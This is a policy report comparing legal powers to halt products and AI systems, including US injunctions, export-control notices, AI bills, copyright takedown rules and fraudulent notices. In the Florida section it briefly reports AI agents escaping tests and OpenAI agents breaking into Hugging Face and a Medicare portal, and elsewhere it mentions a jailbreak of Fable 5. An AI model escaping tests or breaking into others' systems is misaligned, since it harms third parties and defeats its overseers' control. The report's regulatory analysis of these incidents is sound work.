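The US government has no statute like the AI Act, which is partly why it used an export-control notice to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This power gives companies less protection than any other in use. To send a notice, the Commerce Department only has to judge that a product might reach a foreign military or intelligence service. It doesn't have to hear the company's side, publish its evidence or set an end date. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win.

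A private company, a state or the federal government can ask a judge to preserve the status quo while a lawsuit continues, and US courts have two main ways to do this.

A temporary restraining order is for emergencies. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn statements give specific facts showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to a longer period.

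A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, and the judge must give the other side notice. The person asking for it has to show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, that granting it would do less harm than refusing it, and that it serves the public interest. In federal court they also normally have to put up money to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be wrong, though the federal government is exempt. Regulators in the EU procedures don't have to do this. The requirement would discourage a competitor from asking for a stop on a weak claim, but it could also keep a victim with little money from asking.

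In March 2026, Amazon obtained a preliminary injunction against an AI agent that can shop for users of a web browser offered by Perplexity, an AI search company. Amazon had sued in November 2025, complaining that the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as AI. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the dispute, which centred on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The district judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

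The appeals court disagreed and cancelled the injunction on 4 August, having already put it on hold during the appeal, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. The assistant sends pictures of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the help of a tool. They also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. One of its complaints was that the assistant might not choose the best price.

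The two courts disagreed mostly about the law, so a better check of the facts would not have prevented the error. Without the hold on the mistaken order during the appeal, it would have barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon for nearly five months. Amazon can still try other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. The ruling might have been different for an agent that contacts a website directly from its maker's servers.

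### Florida's emergency request

Florida is asking a court to restrict much more than one agent on one website. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The case was in federal court for part of the summer, until a judge sent it back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

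On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's equivalent of a preliminary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), it would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop collecting the data of children under 13 without parental consent. OpenAI would also have to stop misrepresenting the chatbot's safety and change features that make it seem human or prolong conversations.

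Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and the Medicare breach. He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). In the motion, he also points out that OpenAI's leaders have asked the government to impose limits on them.

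The evidence is serious, but much of it doesn't match Florida's requests. The agents' escapes from tests are a reason to control how OpenAI develops and tests its models, but they have little bearing on whether a 15-year-old in Tampa should be able to use ChatGPT for homework. The lawsuit is mostly about what OpenAI told consumers and how its chatbot treated them, and Florida filed it before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. A judge might therefore grant the parts about children and refuse the part about new models.

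That part would also be hard to supervise. A county court would have to decide what counts as a new model and whether the guardrails were independent enough, and OpenAI's laboratories are in California. An order to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT would be clearer, but OpenAI would have to determine which users are under 18 and which are in Florida, and it would make mistakes about both.

The court is not known to have ruled on the request, which Florida filed almost four months after the lawsuit. Amazon also waited about four months for its injunction. Courts can act within a day in an emergency, but both cases moved much more slowly than the Garante did.

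### Proposals before Congress

Three major bills in Congress would give the federal government a power specific to AI, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, so requests like Florida's could continue.

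Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. That could make a suspension hard to review, because a company contesting it would have no fixed standard to cite. The government created the same problem in June, when it stopped Fable 5 without saying what would count as safe.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Advance approval reduces the number of dangerous models released, but it can't replace the power to stop a model after release. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had the government's approval when Amazon found the jailbreak.

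The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties. Both measures would address weaknesses in OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach. An on-site evaluator might have learned of the breach weeks before Australia did, and liability would give the company a financial reason to protect other people's computers. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

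All three bills combine the power to block a model with government testing, so officials would normally have some evidence of their own before acting. This makes the bills closer to Article 93 than to an export-control notice. If Congress wants the new regulator to be able to act within hours, as the Commerce Department did in June, it will have to specify what evidence is enough to block a model before testing is complete, and how long a block can last on that evidence.

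### The powers compared

The table covers powers that authorities and courts can already use, and leaves out the American bills and the Commission's draft rules.

| Power | Trigger | Evidence needed | Is the operator heard first? | How long it lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 79 (systems) | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | An evaluation that finds a breach, then a failure to correct it | Yes, unless urgent | As long as the authority sets, unless the Commission overturns it | Other states, the Commission, national courts |
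| AI Act, Article 93 (models) | Breach of the rules or a systemic risk | An evaluation for risk measures; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | Yes, unless urgent | No fixed limit | EU courts |
| Digital Services Act, Article 70 | Urgent risk of serious damage to users | Prima facie breach, after proceedings open | Not required by the DSA, but TikTok got two days | A set period, renewable | EU courts |
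| GDPR, Articles 58 and 66 | Danger to people's data rights | The authority's first assessment | Not if urgent | Until lifted; three months at most if another country's authority leads | The authority itself, then national courts |
| South Korean privacy recommendation | Problems in how a company handles data | Initial findings | Yes, and the company has to agree | Until the company makes changes | The privacy commission |
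| US export-control notice | Risk that a product reaches a foreign military or intelligence service | The department's own judgment | No | Until lifted | The department; courts on narrow grounds |
| US temporary restraining order | Immediate and irreparable harm | Sworn statements of specific facts | Not always | 14 days in federal court, extendable | The same court |
| US preliminary injunction | Irreparable harm during a lawsuit | A probable win, with the balance of harm and the public interest in favour | Yes | Until the case ends | An appeals court |

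## How copyright notice and takedown works and how often notices are faulty

Amazon had to convince a judge before it could keep Perplexity's shopping assistant off its website, and an appeals court then overruled the judge. If Amazon had instead found one of its photographs on a stranger's blog, it could have emailed the blog's host, which would probably have removed the picture without involving a court or looking closely at the claim. US law has encouraged hosts to respond to copyright claims this way since 1998, and copyright owners have probably used the process billions of times.

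### What section 512 requires

Section 512 was a compromise between copyright owners, who feared copying on a vast scale, and internet companies, which feared lawsuits over everything their users posted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, it protects a service from most claims over its users' infringement. To keep that protection, the service doesn't have to search for pirated material, but it has to remove material "expeditiously" when an owner sends a proper notice. A service that ignores notices breaks no rule, but it loses the protection.

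The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists six things that a notice must contain:

1. the signature of someone with authority to act for the copyright owner
2. the name of the copied work, or a representative list if there are many on one site
3. the material to remove, with enough detail for the service to find it
4. the sender's contact details
5. a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law allows this use
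6. a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

The oath in a takedown notice covers only the sender's authority to act for the copyright owner. Someone who falsely swears to represent a film studio commits perjury, but a studio's real agent who names the wrong video does not. The sender doesn't have to attach any evidence. If a notice lacks a signature or one of the required statements but identifies the work, the material and the sender, the service can't safely disregard it without first helping the sender complete it. The service therefore has much more reason to check that a notice is complete than to check that it is true.

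After removing something it hosts, the service must promptly tell the user who posted it. The user can reply with a counter-notice, but must swear that the removal was a mistake, give a name, address and telephone number, and agree to be sued in a federal court. The service sends a copy to the complainant and restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant has gone to court by then.

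Suppose a history teacher posts a lesson that includes a short film clip. A studio complains, the host removes the lesson on Tuesday 2 March 2027, and the teacher sends a counter-notice that afternoon. If the studio never answers, the host must restore the lesson between 16 and 22 March to keep its protection. Even though the teacher replied within hours, the lesson is down for about as long as Fable 5 was offline. The delay gives the studio time to sue, but it is just as long when the studio's mistake is obvious.

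Search engines have fewer duties. A search engine that drops a link after a notice doesn't have to tell the website's owner or restore the link.

### Why a service gains little by checking

Section 512 also protects a service from liability to the person whose material it removes, even if the material turns out to be lawful, as long as the service acts in good faith and follows the counter-notice procedure.

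Suppose a video host receives a notice about a clip that earns it $2 a year, and a lawyer would charge $100 to judge whether the notice is right. Removing the clip costs the host $2. If the host leaves the clip up and the notice is right, a court could award the copyright owner between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Even a 1% chance of paying the minimum would make leaving the clip up cost $7.50 on average. The cheapest choice is therefore to remove the clip without checking the notice, and the most expensive is to pay the lawyer. The uploader's loss doesn't affect the host's choice because the host doesn't bear it.

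A similar law for AI would have a similar effect. If a cloud company had to pay for leaving a harmful agent running but never for suspending a harmless one, such as a bookkeeper's AI assistant, it would have little reason to read the logs before suspending an agent.

The host's decision also depends on whether courts would hold it responsible for what its users copy, and that has become less likely. A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices about their illegal downloads. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a provider must have encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the downloads was not enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the decision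 will also make it harder to hold online platforms and AI companies liable for their users' infringement.

Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but thought the Court's reasoning left internet providers little reason to keep following section 512. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most services to follow it anyway as extra protection. If Sotomayor is right, services may move from removing too much to ignoring notices. They still won't have a reason to check notices unless they face consequences both for removing lawful material and for ignoring valid notices.

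### Three studies of takedown notices

Services and copyright owners mostly keep their notices private, so researchers knew little about how many were faulty. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield could point to only a few earlier reviews, including one that Urban published with Laura Quilter in 2006. They carried out three studies of their own.

The first study surveyed and interviewed about three dozen services and notice senders in confidence. Most of the services received few notices, and a person usually read them. Some received enormous numbers of software-generated notices and had begun using software to process them. Others went further than the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. As copyright owners automated more of their notices, the large services automated more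 of their replies, until most claims got little or no human review.

Both sides still valued the system. Copyright owners relied on it as a cheaper and easier alternative to lawsuits, though they complained that foreign piracy sites ignored their notices. Takedown therefore leaves some infringing material online, and it also removes some lawful material.

For the second study, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample from more than 108 million requests that Lumen had received over six months. Lumen is a public archive of takedown notices, founded at Harvard in 2002 as Chilling Effects. Graduate law students read the sampled requests and coded them by hand. Most had been sent to Google's web search, and all appeared to come from automated systems. The third study applied the same method to requests about Google Image Search, whose senders were mostly individuals and small businesses.

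| | Web search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sender | An agent using software | A person or small business |
| Requests of questionable validity | Nearly 30% | 70% |
| Requests that raised a fair use question | 1 in 14 | 1 in 9, leaving out the largest sender |
| Counter-notices | None | None |

Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission, such as quoting a film in order to criticise it.

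Amateurs did only somewhat worse than the automated systems once one person's requests are excluded. That person sent 53% of the image requests, all probably invalid, which raised the share of questionable requests to 70%. Among the remaining requests, about 36% were questionable (17 of every 47). Anyone who plans to count harm reports about AI should worry about the same problem, because one persistent complainant can account for most of the errors in the whole system.

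### What "questionable" means

Urban and colleagues called requests "questionable" if they raised doubts about their validity, and no court ruled on any of them. In the web search sample, one request in 25 targeted material that didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. The researchers called such requests fundamentally flawed and estimated that senders made about 4.5 million of them in the six months studied.

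The other doubts were less serious. About 15% of the requests may not have identified the work or the copy clearly enough. A badly written notice can still be about a pirated film, and more than two-thirds of the web search requests concerned sites for finding torrents or shared files, where piracy is common. Some requests raised a fair use question, which a court might have decided either way. Others pointed to websites that had already closed, so removing the links did no harm.

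The figure of nearly 30% estimates how many automated requests a careful reader would have stopped to examine. The share that would have removed something lawful was probably much smaller, and 4% is a reasonable starting point for estimating it. A regulator would want the larger figure when deciding how many staff it needs to check AI harm reports, and something closer to 4% when estimating how often suspensions would hit innocent developers.

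A more serious limitation is that the data come from Google's search engine, which receives far more notices than a typical service. The samples therefore don't show how many notices are faulty at a small web host where an employee reads each one, and the interviews suggest that most services are of that kind. The lack of counter-notices in the two samples is also weak evidence, because search engines don't have to restore links when someone objects. The interviews are stronger evidence, since the services Urban and colleagues spoke to generally called the counter-notice procedure impractical and said that people rarely used it.

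Google also helped to pay for the research, through a gift to the American Assembly at Columbia University, where Karaganis worked. Google processes huge numbers of notices and could benefit from evidence that many are faulty. Urban and colleagues say that neither Google nor their other funder, the Sloan Foundation, directed the work or saw any results before publication. Other researchers can test the findings by drawing their own sample from Lumen. The funding is a good reason to do so, but it doesn't account for the requests that named one work and targeted another.

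In the March 2017 revision of their study, Urban and colleagues still found surprisingly high shares of questionable notices from both software and people. They propose making senders swear that the claim itself is accurate, ending the compulsory ten-day wait, and putting notices in a central archive that anyone could search.

### Billions of automated claims

Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in 2025, compared with 250,000 notices in a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. That is about 160 requests a second. Most of the recent rise came from one sender, Link-Busters. Many of the requested web addresses had never been in Google's index, so those requests removed nothing, but Google still had to process them.

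YouTube handles most copyright claims through Content ID, a private system that goes beyond section 512. Copyright owners supply recordings, and software compares every upload with them. When it finds a match, it applies the rule the owner chose, such as blocking the video, tracking it or collecting its advertising revenue. Owners chose to collect the revenue for over 90% of claims in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Most claims therefore cost the uploader money but leave the video online.

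Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues tested YouTube's Content ID by uploading recordings and compositions whose copyright status they knew (*Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, preliminary draft, 2026). The software was generally good at recognising music, but the system flagged nearly half of the uploads it should have left alone, often because ownership records were incomplete or unverified. For example, YouTube doesn't ask owners when a copyright expires, so the system can keep enforcing claims to music in the public domain. It also flagged about 90% of works from major record labels but only about half of those from other labels, so it was more likely to miss real infringements of smaller owners' works.

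Better matching software wouldn't correct the mistakes that come from faulty ownership records.

YouTube's own figures seem much more reassuring. Uploaders disputed about 13 million of roughly 2.5 billion claims in 2025 (0.51%), and 67% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favor. That is about 8.5 million successful disputes, or roughly one for every 300 claims.

The two sets of figures can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 uploads contain music that someone else owns, and the system flags 810 of them, along with 48 of the 100 lawful uploads. Nearly half of the lawful uploads get a claim, but fewer than 6% of all claims are mistaken. Most of the 48 people wrongly flagged might not bother to object, particularly if their videos earn little, so the low dispute rate is a poor measure of accuracy. Arnórsson and colleagues' figure also has limits,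 because they chose the test uploads and ordinary uploads may be easier to classify.

A successful dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong either, because a claim expires if the owner doesn't answer the dispute within 30 days, as YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains. In a small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, all 29 disputes succeeded, but owners expressly approved only eight and didn't answer the other 21. Some of the owners who didn't answer may have known they were wrong, while others may have thought the video wasn't worth arguing over. A similar rule would be useful for AI suspensions that rest on a private complaint, because a complainant who had lost interest couldn't keep a system offline by doing nothing.

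### How one notice removed 8,100 repositories

A justified complaint can still lead to a suspension that is far too broad. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code that accidentally included a file anyone could use to reconstruct the program's source code. Copies soon appeared on GitHub, where developers store projects in online folders called repositories. Anthropic's lawyers sent GitHub a notice that named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks, which are copies that other developers make and can then change. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

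GitHub had tried to prevent such accidents since 2014. Its system links forks to the original repository, so disabling one automatically disables all of them. In *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub promised to separate the forks and remove only those that a notice specifically identified, because a fork can differ a great deal from the original. But it made an exception in this case because, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), the network had more than 100 repositories and the notice claimed that most forks infringed as much as the original did. Ars Technica quotes a GitHub note that gives the same claim as the reason.

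The claim was wrong. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports a company spokesperson's explanation that the named repository belonged to a network connected to Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository. Many of the disabled forks were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published. Within hours, the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*.

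GitHub restored the roughly 8,000 other repositories quickly because Anthropic admitted its mistake. If Anthropic had stood by its notice, the owners would have had to send counter-notices, give their addresses and wait at least ten business days. GitHub could probably have avoided the problem by checking a few of the forks for the leaked files. Instead, it acted on a general allegation about thousands of projects, with details of fewer than 100.

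Ten weeks later the US order against Fable 5 had the same fault and shut out users whom nobody had accused.

### Faster removal under the Take It Down Act

Congress used notice and takedown again in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which covers intimate images published without consent. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed request with contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that they did not consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

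| | Section 512 | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the complainant swears under penalty of perjury | Authority to act for the owner | Nothing |
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| What a service risks by refusing a valid request | Its protection against damages | A civil penalty |
| Must the service tell the person who posted? | Yes, for material it hosts | No |
| How the person who posted can get the material back | Counter-notice, then 10 to 14 business days | The Act provides no way |

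The 48-hour rule took effect on 19 May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and can seek $53,088 for each violation (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). Before the rule took effect, the agency's chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (full list in FTC (2026)). In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests platforms had ignored.

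Platforms have even less reason to check requests to remove intimate images than to check copyright notices. The Act protects them when they remove an image in good faith and the circumstances make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully, even if it later proves lawful. A platform that wrongly refuses could face a penalty of more than $50,000. Staff can see at once whether a picture is intimate, which should stop some bad requests, but they can rarely tell from the picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

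The law professor Jess Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) summarises other critics' objections that platforms may have to remove lawful pictures and that the people who posted them have no way to contest the removal.

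The case for fast removal is much stronger for intimate images than for copyright. An intimate image can spread to thousands of people within hours, and no later ruling can undo that, while a film studio can usually recover some of its losses in court. Congress also had good reason not to copy section 512's counter-notice, which requires the complainant to sue to keep material offline after the other side objects. Under that rule, an abusive former partner could put a picture back online unless the victim could afford a lawyer.

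But Congress could have allowed a reply without that consequence. The platform could keep the picture offline while someone other than the person who removed it reviewed the objection. A photographer whose lawful work was taken down after a false request could then submit the model's signed consent form, and the victim of a real violation would be no less protected during the review.

The Act also does not require platforms to publish the requests they receive or their responses. Copyright researchers could count mistakes because Google and other services sent the notices they received to the Lumen database. Unless platforms keep similar records and let researchers see them, with victims' identities protected, it will be very hard to find out how often platforms remove the wrong picture under the 48-hour rule.

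## Deliberately false notices and the chilling effect of takedowns

Lumen, the archive researchers used to count careless copyright notices, also holds tens of thousands of notices whose senders appear to have lied on purpose. Most of these senders want to remove a news article about themselves or a paying client rather than protect a copyright, and a takedown notice is faster and cheaper than a libel suit.

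### How to erase an article by copying it

Shreya Tewari, a research fellow at Lumen, calls the usual method the "back-dated article" technique. It has five steps:

1. The fraudster copies the article onto another website, often one that looks like a news site.
2. They give the copy a date earlier than that of the real article.
3. They send a notice to Google or to the company hosting the real article, which names the copy as the original and the original as the theft.
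4. The service compares the two pages and removes the real article.
5. The fraudster deletes the copy, so the story is no longer available from either site.

A reviewer who compares the two pages sees the same text and an earlier date on the copy, so the case looks exactly like genuine plagiarism.

Rueckert (2023), in *The Gravediggers*, traced one such case through documents leaked from Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation-management firm. In January 2018 Daniel Sánchez, a reporter at the small Mexican outlet Página 66, published an investigation of a surveillance company with links to corruption and tax fraud. Callers claiming to be lawyers asked him to take it down, and he later received an email signed by a "Compliance Department" of the European Union, but he left the article up.

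In January 2020 someone using the name Humberto Herrera Rincón Gallardo complained to DigitalOcean, the American company that hosted Página 66. The complaint linked to a copy of the article with an earlier date and Gallardo's name as author. DigitalOcean told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site. He appealed without success and then removed it. The leaked documents show that the founder of the surveillance company's parent group had paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to remove 13 articles, including this one, and to clean up three search terms. The real Gallardo says someone used his name without his consent.

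A counter-notice could have led to a court case in Arizona, which neither Sánchez nor the press-freedom groups advising him could afford. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes the same trick being used against a British think tank's article about a public-relations firm. The article's author, who had more legal confidence than Sánchez, sent Google a counter-notice and got the article restored. He then searched Lumen for the notice's odd phrase "completely infringing" and found 180 more notices that used it, all from "Media Corporations" that he believes don't exist.

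Forged claims often leave traces. Plagiarism Today's *When the Plagiarist Sends the DMCA Notice* describes a blog with posts dated as early as 2014 on a domain first registered in 2016. Google told Tax Policy Associates that its software and staff look for backdating, but it had accepted notices in which several invented companies each claimed to have written the same article.

Some fraudsters file false notices without using a copy of the article. The Insider's *Putin's bodyguard, high-ranking officials, and mafia bosses pose as journalists* reports that representatives of powerful Russians have complained to Google about articles in the names of the journalists who wrote them, so the claims appear to come from the rightful authors.

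### What Lumen's records show

Tewari found almost 34,000 notices that looked like deliberate fraud among those Lumen received between June 2019 and January 2022. They came from 30 senders, who targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship*. The targeted articles generally accused the same set of people of corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct.

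Lumen's researchers later tied over 33,000 more notices to one Russian oligarch. Lumen's *A Russian oligarch is still trying to erase himself from the internet* puts the total at more than 89,000 suspect notices. In 2024, Lumen's *Takedowns* described a similar campaign over articles about a Russian Olympian, in which over 2,000 notices were sent under a single name.

Far fewer articles disappeared than these figures suggest. The post about the oligarch describes notices against pages that seem to be fake themselves. Its author suspects that one group runs both the supposed originals and the supposed copies in order to remove a single real article. Tewari told Rueckert that in one large study she had found over 300 articles that fraudsters had succeeded in removing. If those came from the same 34,000 notices, the senders needed more than a hundred notices for each success. That is still worthwhile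 for someone hiding a scandal, because each notice costs almost nothing to send.

Lumen can also miss frauds, because it holds only the notices that services choose to share. The researcher Courtney Radsch points out that Meta doesn't publish its notices as Google does (Waugh, 2026, *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*). Outsiders usually learn of a false claim on Facebook or Instagram only if the victim talks about it.

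Other forgers fake court rulings. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Lumen to examine 700 court orders that people had sent to Google over four years. Close to 200 were forged, fraudulent or highly suspicious, and at least 80 of those were outright forgeries, according to Harvard Law School. Some cases had an invented defendant, and in others the court had ruled by default because nobody had told the defendant about the lawsuit.

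Volokh's findings are evidence that fraud would continue even if a service acted only after adjudication. A company that received an order to shut down an AI system would still have to ask the court whether the order was real, and a real order could still rest on a sham case. Adam Holland, who manages Lumen, thought services that could no longer trust court orders would have to stop honoring such requests, spend far more on checking them, or accept more mistakes, both in honoring invalid requests and in refusing valid ones.

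### Paid takedowns in 2026

In the summer of 2026 YouTube removed the entire channel of Monitori, a Georgian news outlet, after three accounts claimed copyright in three of its videos. One video showed the luxury handbags of a politician's wife. *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026), an investigation by OCCRP, reports that a journalist posing as a customer wrote to one of the complainants, who asked for a link to the channel she wanted to "terminate" so that he could quote a price. Monitori belongs to OCCRP, which is a network of reporters.

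The man said he worked from India and his agency charged between $3,000 and $5,000. He didn't know who wanted Monitori's channel removed, because the job had come through another vendor. When the journalist revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his claims for $380 a video. The only evidence for his agency's prices is what he told someone he thought was a buyer, but his contact details came from YouTube's notice, and the channel had disappeared.

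YouTube restored the channel by 5 August, within about ten days of Monitori contacting the company. Facebook had meanwhile removed Monitori's page over another false claim, and restored it after Monitori objected.

Press Gazette, a British trade magazine for journalists, lost two articles from Google's search results. Both were critical of Clickout Media, a company that promotes casinos online. In the second case, in June 2026, a sender called DRF Corporation falsely claimed that the magazine had copied its article from a Reddit post. The post was about something else, as anyone who opened both pages would have seen. Each article returned to the results after a few days. Google never told the magazine about either removal, and the magazine found out from search specialists who were following the story.

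DRF Corporation has filed more than 10,000 requests. Google declined to comment to Waugh, but had said earlier that the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid notices. That is probably true, since a few companies send millions of requests. But a small publisher's article can still disappear because of a sender with no record.

The 2026 attacks caused shorter losses than the one on Página 66, partly because the victims were journalists who could make the story public. Even a few days can be enough if the fraudster only needs to hide an article during an election or business deal. Search specialists told Waugh that attackers target the same page repeatedly, so a publisher may have to win several disputes over it.

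### Why the penalty for lying deters so few people

Under Section 512(f), anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something infringes copyright is liable for the damage, including the victim's legal fees. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2020), an American digital-rights group, argues that the provision has not curbed abuse.

*Lenz v. Universal* shows that the law poses little risk to careless senders of takedown notices. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. Lenz sent a counter-notice, got the video back after about six weeks, and sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that an owner who sincerely believes the use is unfair is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable. Lenz and Universal settled in 2018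 without a trial on whether Universal had broken the rule.

*LA Times editorial addresses outdated DMCA*, a post on The Illusion of More that defends copyright owners, treats the removal of Lenz's video as a mistake made without malice. It adds that companies caught deliberately misusing takedowns usually back down. That may well be true of a games company trying to suppress a bad review, because it has a reputation and customers to lose, but it is much less likely to be true of a seller who uses false names.

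Someone who backdates a copy can't rely on the *Lenz* ruling, because they know their claim is false. They also commit perjury by claiming to represent the article's owner. But being hard to find protects them. Radsch told Waugh that, as far as she could tell, nobody had ever enforced the criminal penalty in cases targeting journalists.

A victim who finds the sender has little to gain by suing. Tax Policy Associates thinks damages would usually be very small, although legal fees could be large. Even if Sánchez had won, he could have recovered only his legal costs. If one fraudulent takedown in every 1,000 led to a judgment of $100,000 and the seller paid it, the average cost to the seller would be $100 per job, against a fee of at least $3,000. Raising damages would help less than making it easier to identify senders and the people who hire them.

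Google can afford to look for deliberately false notices. In November 2023 it sued two men it believed were in Vietnam, and others it couldn't name. It accused them of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival online shops. Google had reason to sue because it was dealing with all of those notices, while each shop had lost only some sales. The lawsuit doesn't seem to have ended the market for takedowns. In July 2026 Waugh found dozens of people offering them on the freelance site Fiverr, some for as little as €20 a request.

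Some defenders of notice and takedown accept that false notices are a lasting problem. Tushnet, a law professor, told the US Senate that people use invalid notices to extort money from creators and suppress political speech, but that the alternatives already tried were worse. Her argument is strongest for copyright, where taking down millions of pirated films justifies some mistakes. For AI systems, there will probably be far fewer valid reports, so false reports from a few hundred determined liars could make up a much larger share of the total.

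### What people do after receiving a notice

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear a complaint or penalty. Honest notices can cause it as well as false ones. Researchers have tried to measure it by asking people what they would do, checking what happened to their posts, and counting how much they posted afterwards.

Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, used the first approach. In March 2014 he surveyed 1,212 people through an online crowdsourcing service and asked them to imagine several situations, such as receiving a personal legal notice about something they had posted. Three-quarters said that the notice would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had made themselves. He also asked whether they would be more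 careful:

| What respondents imagined | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a legal notice | 81% | 59% |
| A friend posting about receiving one | 76% | 77% |
| Government monitoring | 78% | 78% |
| Monitoring by an internet company | 61% | 65% |

Only 34% said they would challenge a notice they believed was wrong, while 36% said they would not and the rest didn't know. Among those who would not or were unsure, 81% cited the cost of a legal challenge and 53% wanted to avoid trouble. Younger people and women were less likely to resist.

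The percentages are large, but they are people's predictions of their own behavior. Someone who says they would be more careful may forget within a week. Some of that care is also what the law intends, such as checking whether a song is free to use. The search figures show how much the wording matters. A notice sent to a friend worried people more than one they received themselves, and Penney suspects this is because the friend's notice concerned illegal downloads.

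For his doctoral thesis, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, Penney took 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts from notices in Lumen and visited each one. The material named in the notice was offline in 88% of the blog cases and 97% of the Twitter cases. He counts this as evidence of a chilling effect because the owners could have sent a counter-notice or posted the material again.

Material that stays offline after a service removes it is limited evidence of a chilling effect, because someone caught sharing a pirated film has good reason not to object. Penney judged that a fair use or similar defense was likely or possible in about 27% of the blog cases and 34% of the Twitter cases, so lawful material probably made up a minority of what disappeared. Posts with a stronger defense were more likely to be online, which suggests that Google and Twitter were rejecting some bad notices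 or that people were contesting them.

Penney found that 13% of the blog owners had deleted or moved their blogs and 11% of the Twitter users had deleted or locked their accounts. These people gave up much more than the disputed post. But people also abandon blogs for ordinary reasons, and Penney had no comparison group of people without notices to show how often that happens.

*Privacy and Legal Automation* (Penney, 2019) combines the survey and the visits. It adds that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the chilling effect, and that women and poorer people are probably affected more than others.

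Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, collected 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 accounts that had received copyright notices in January and February 2020, according to Lumen. They used an interrupted time series design to compare each account's activity before and after its notice. On average, the accounts posted less after the notice, and their daily activity, which had been rising, began to decline.

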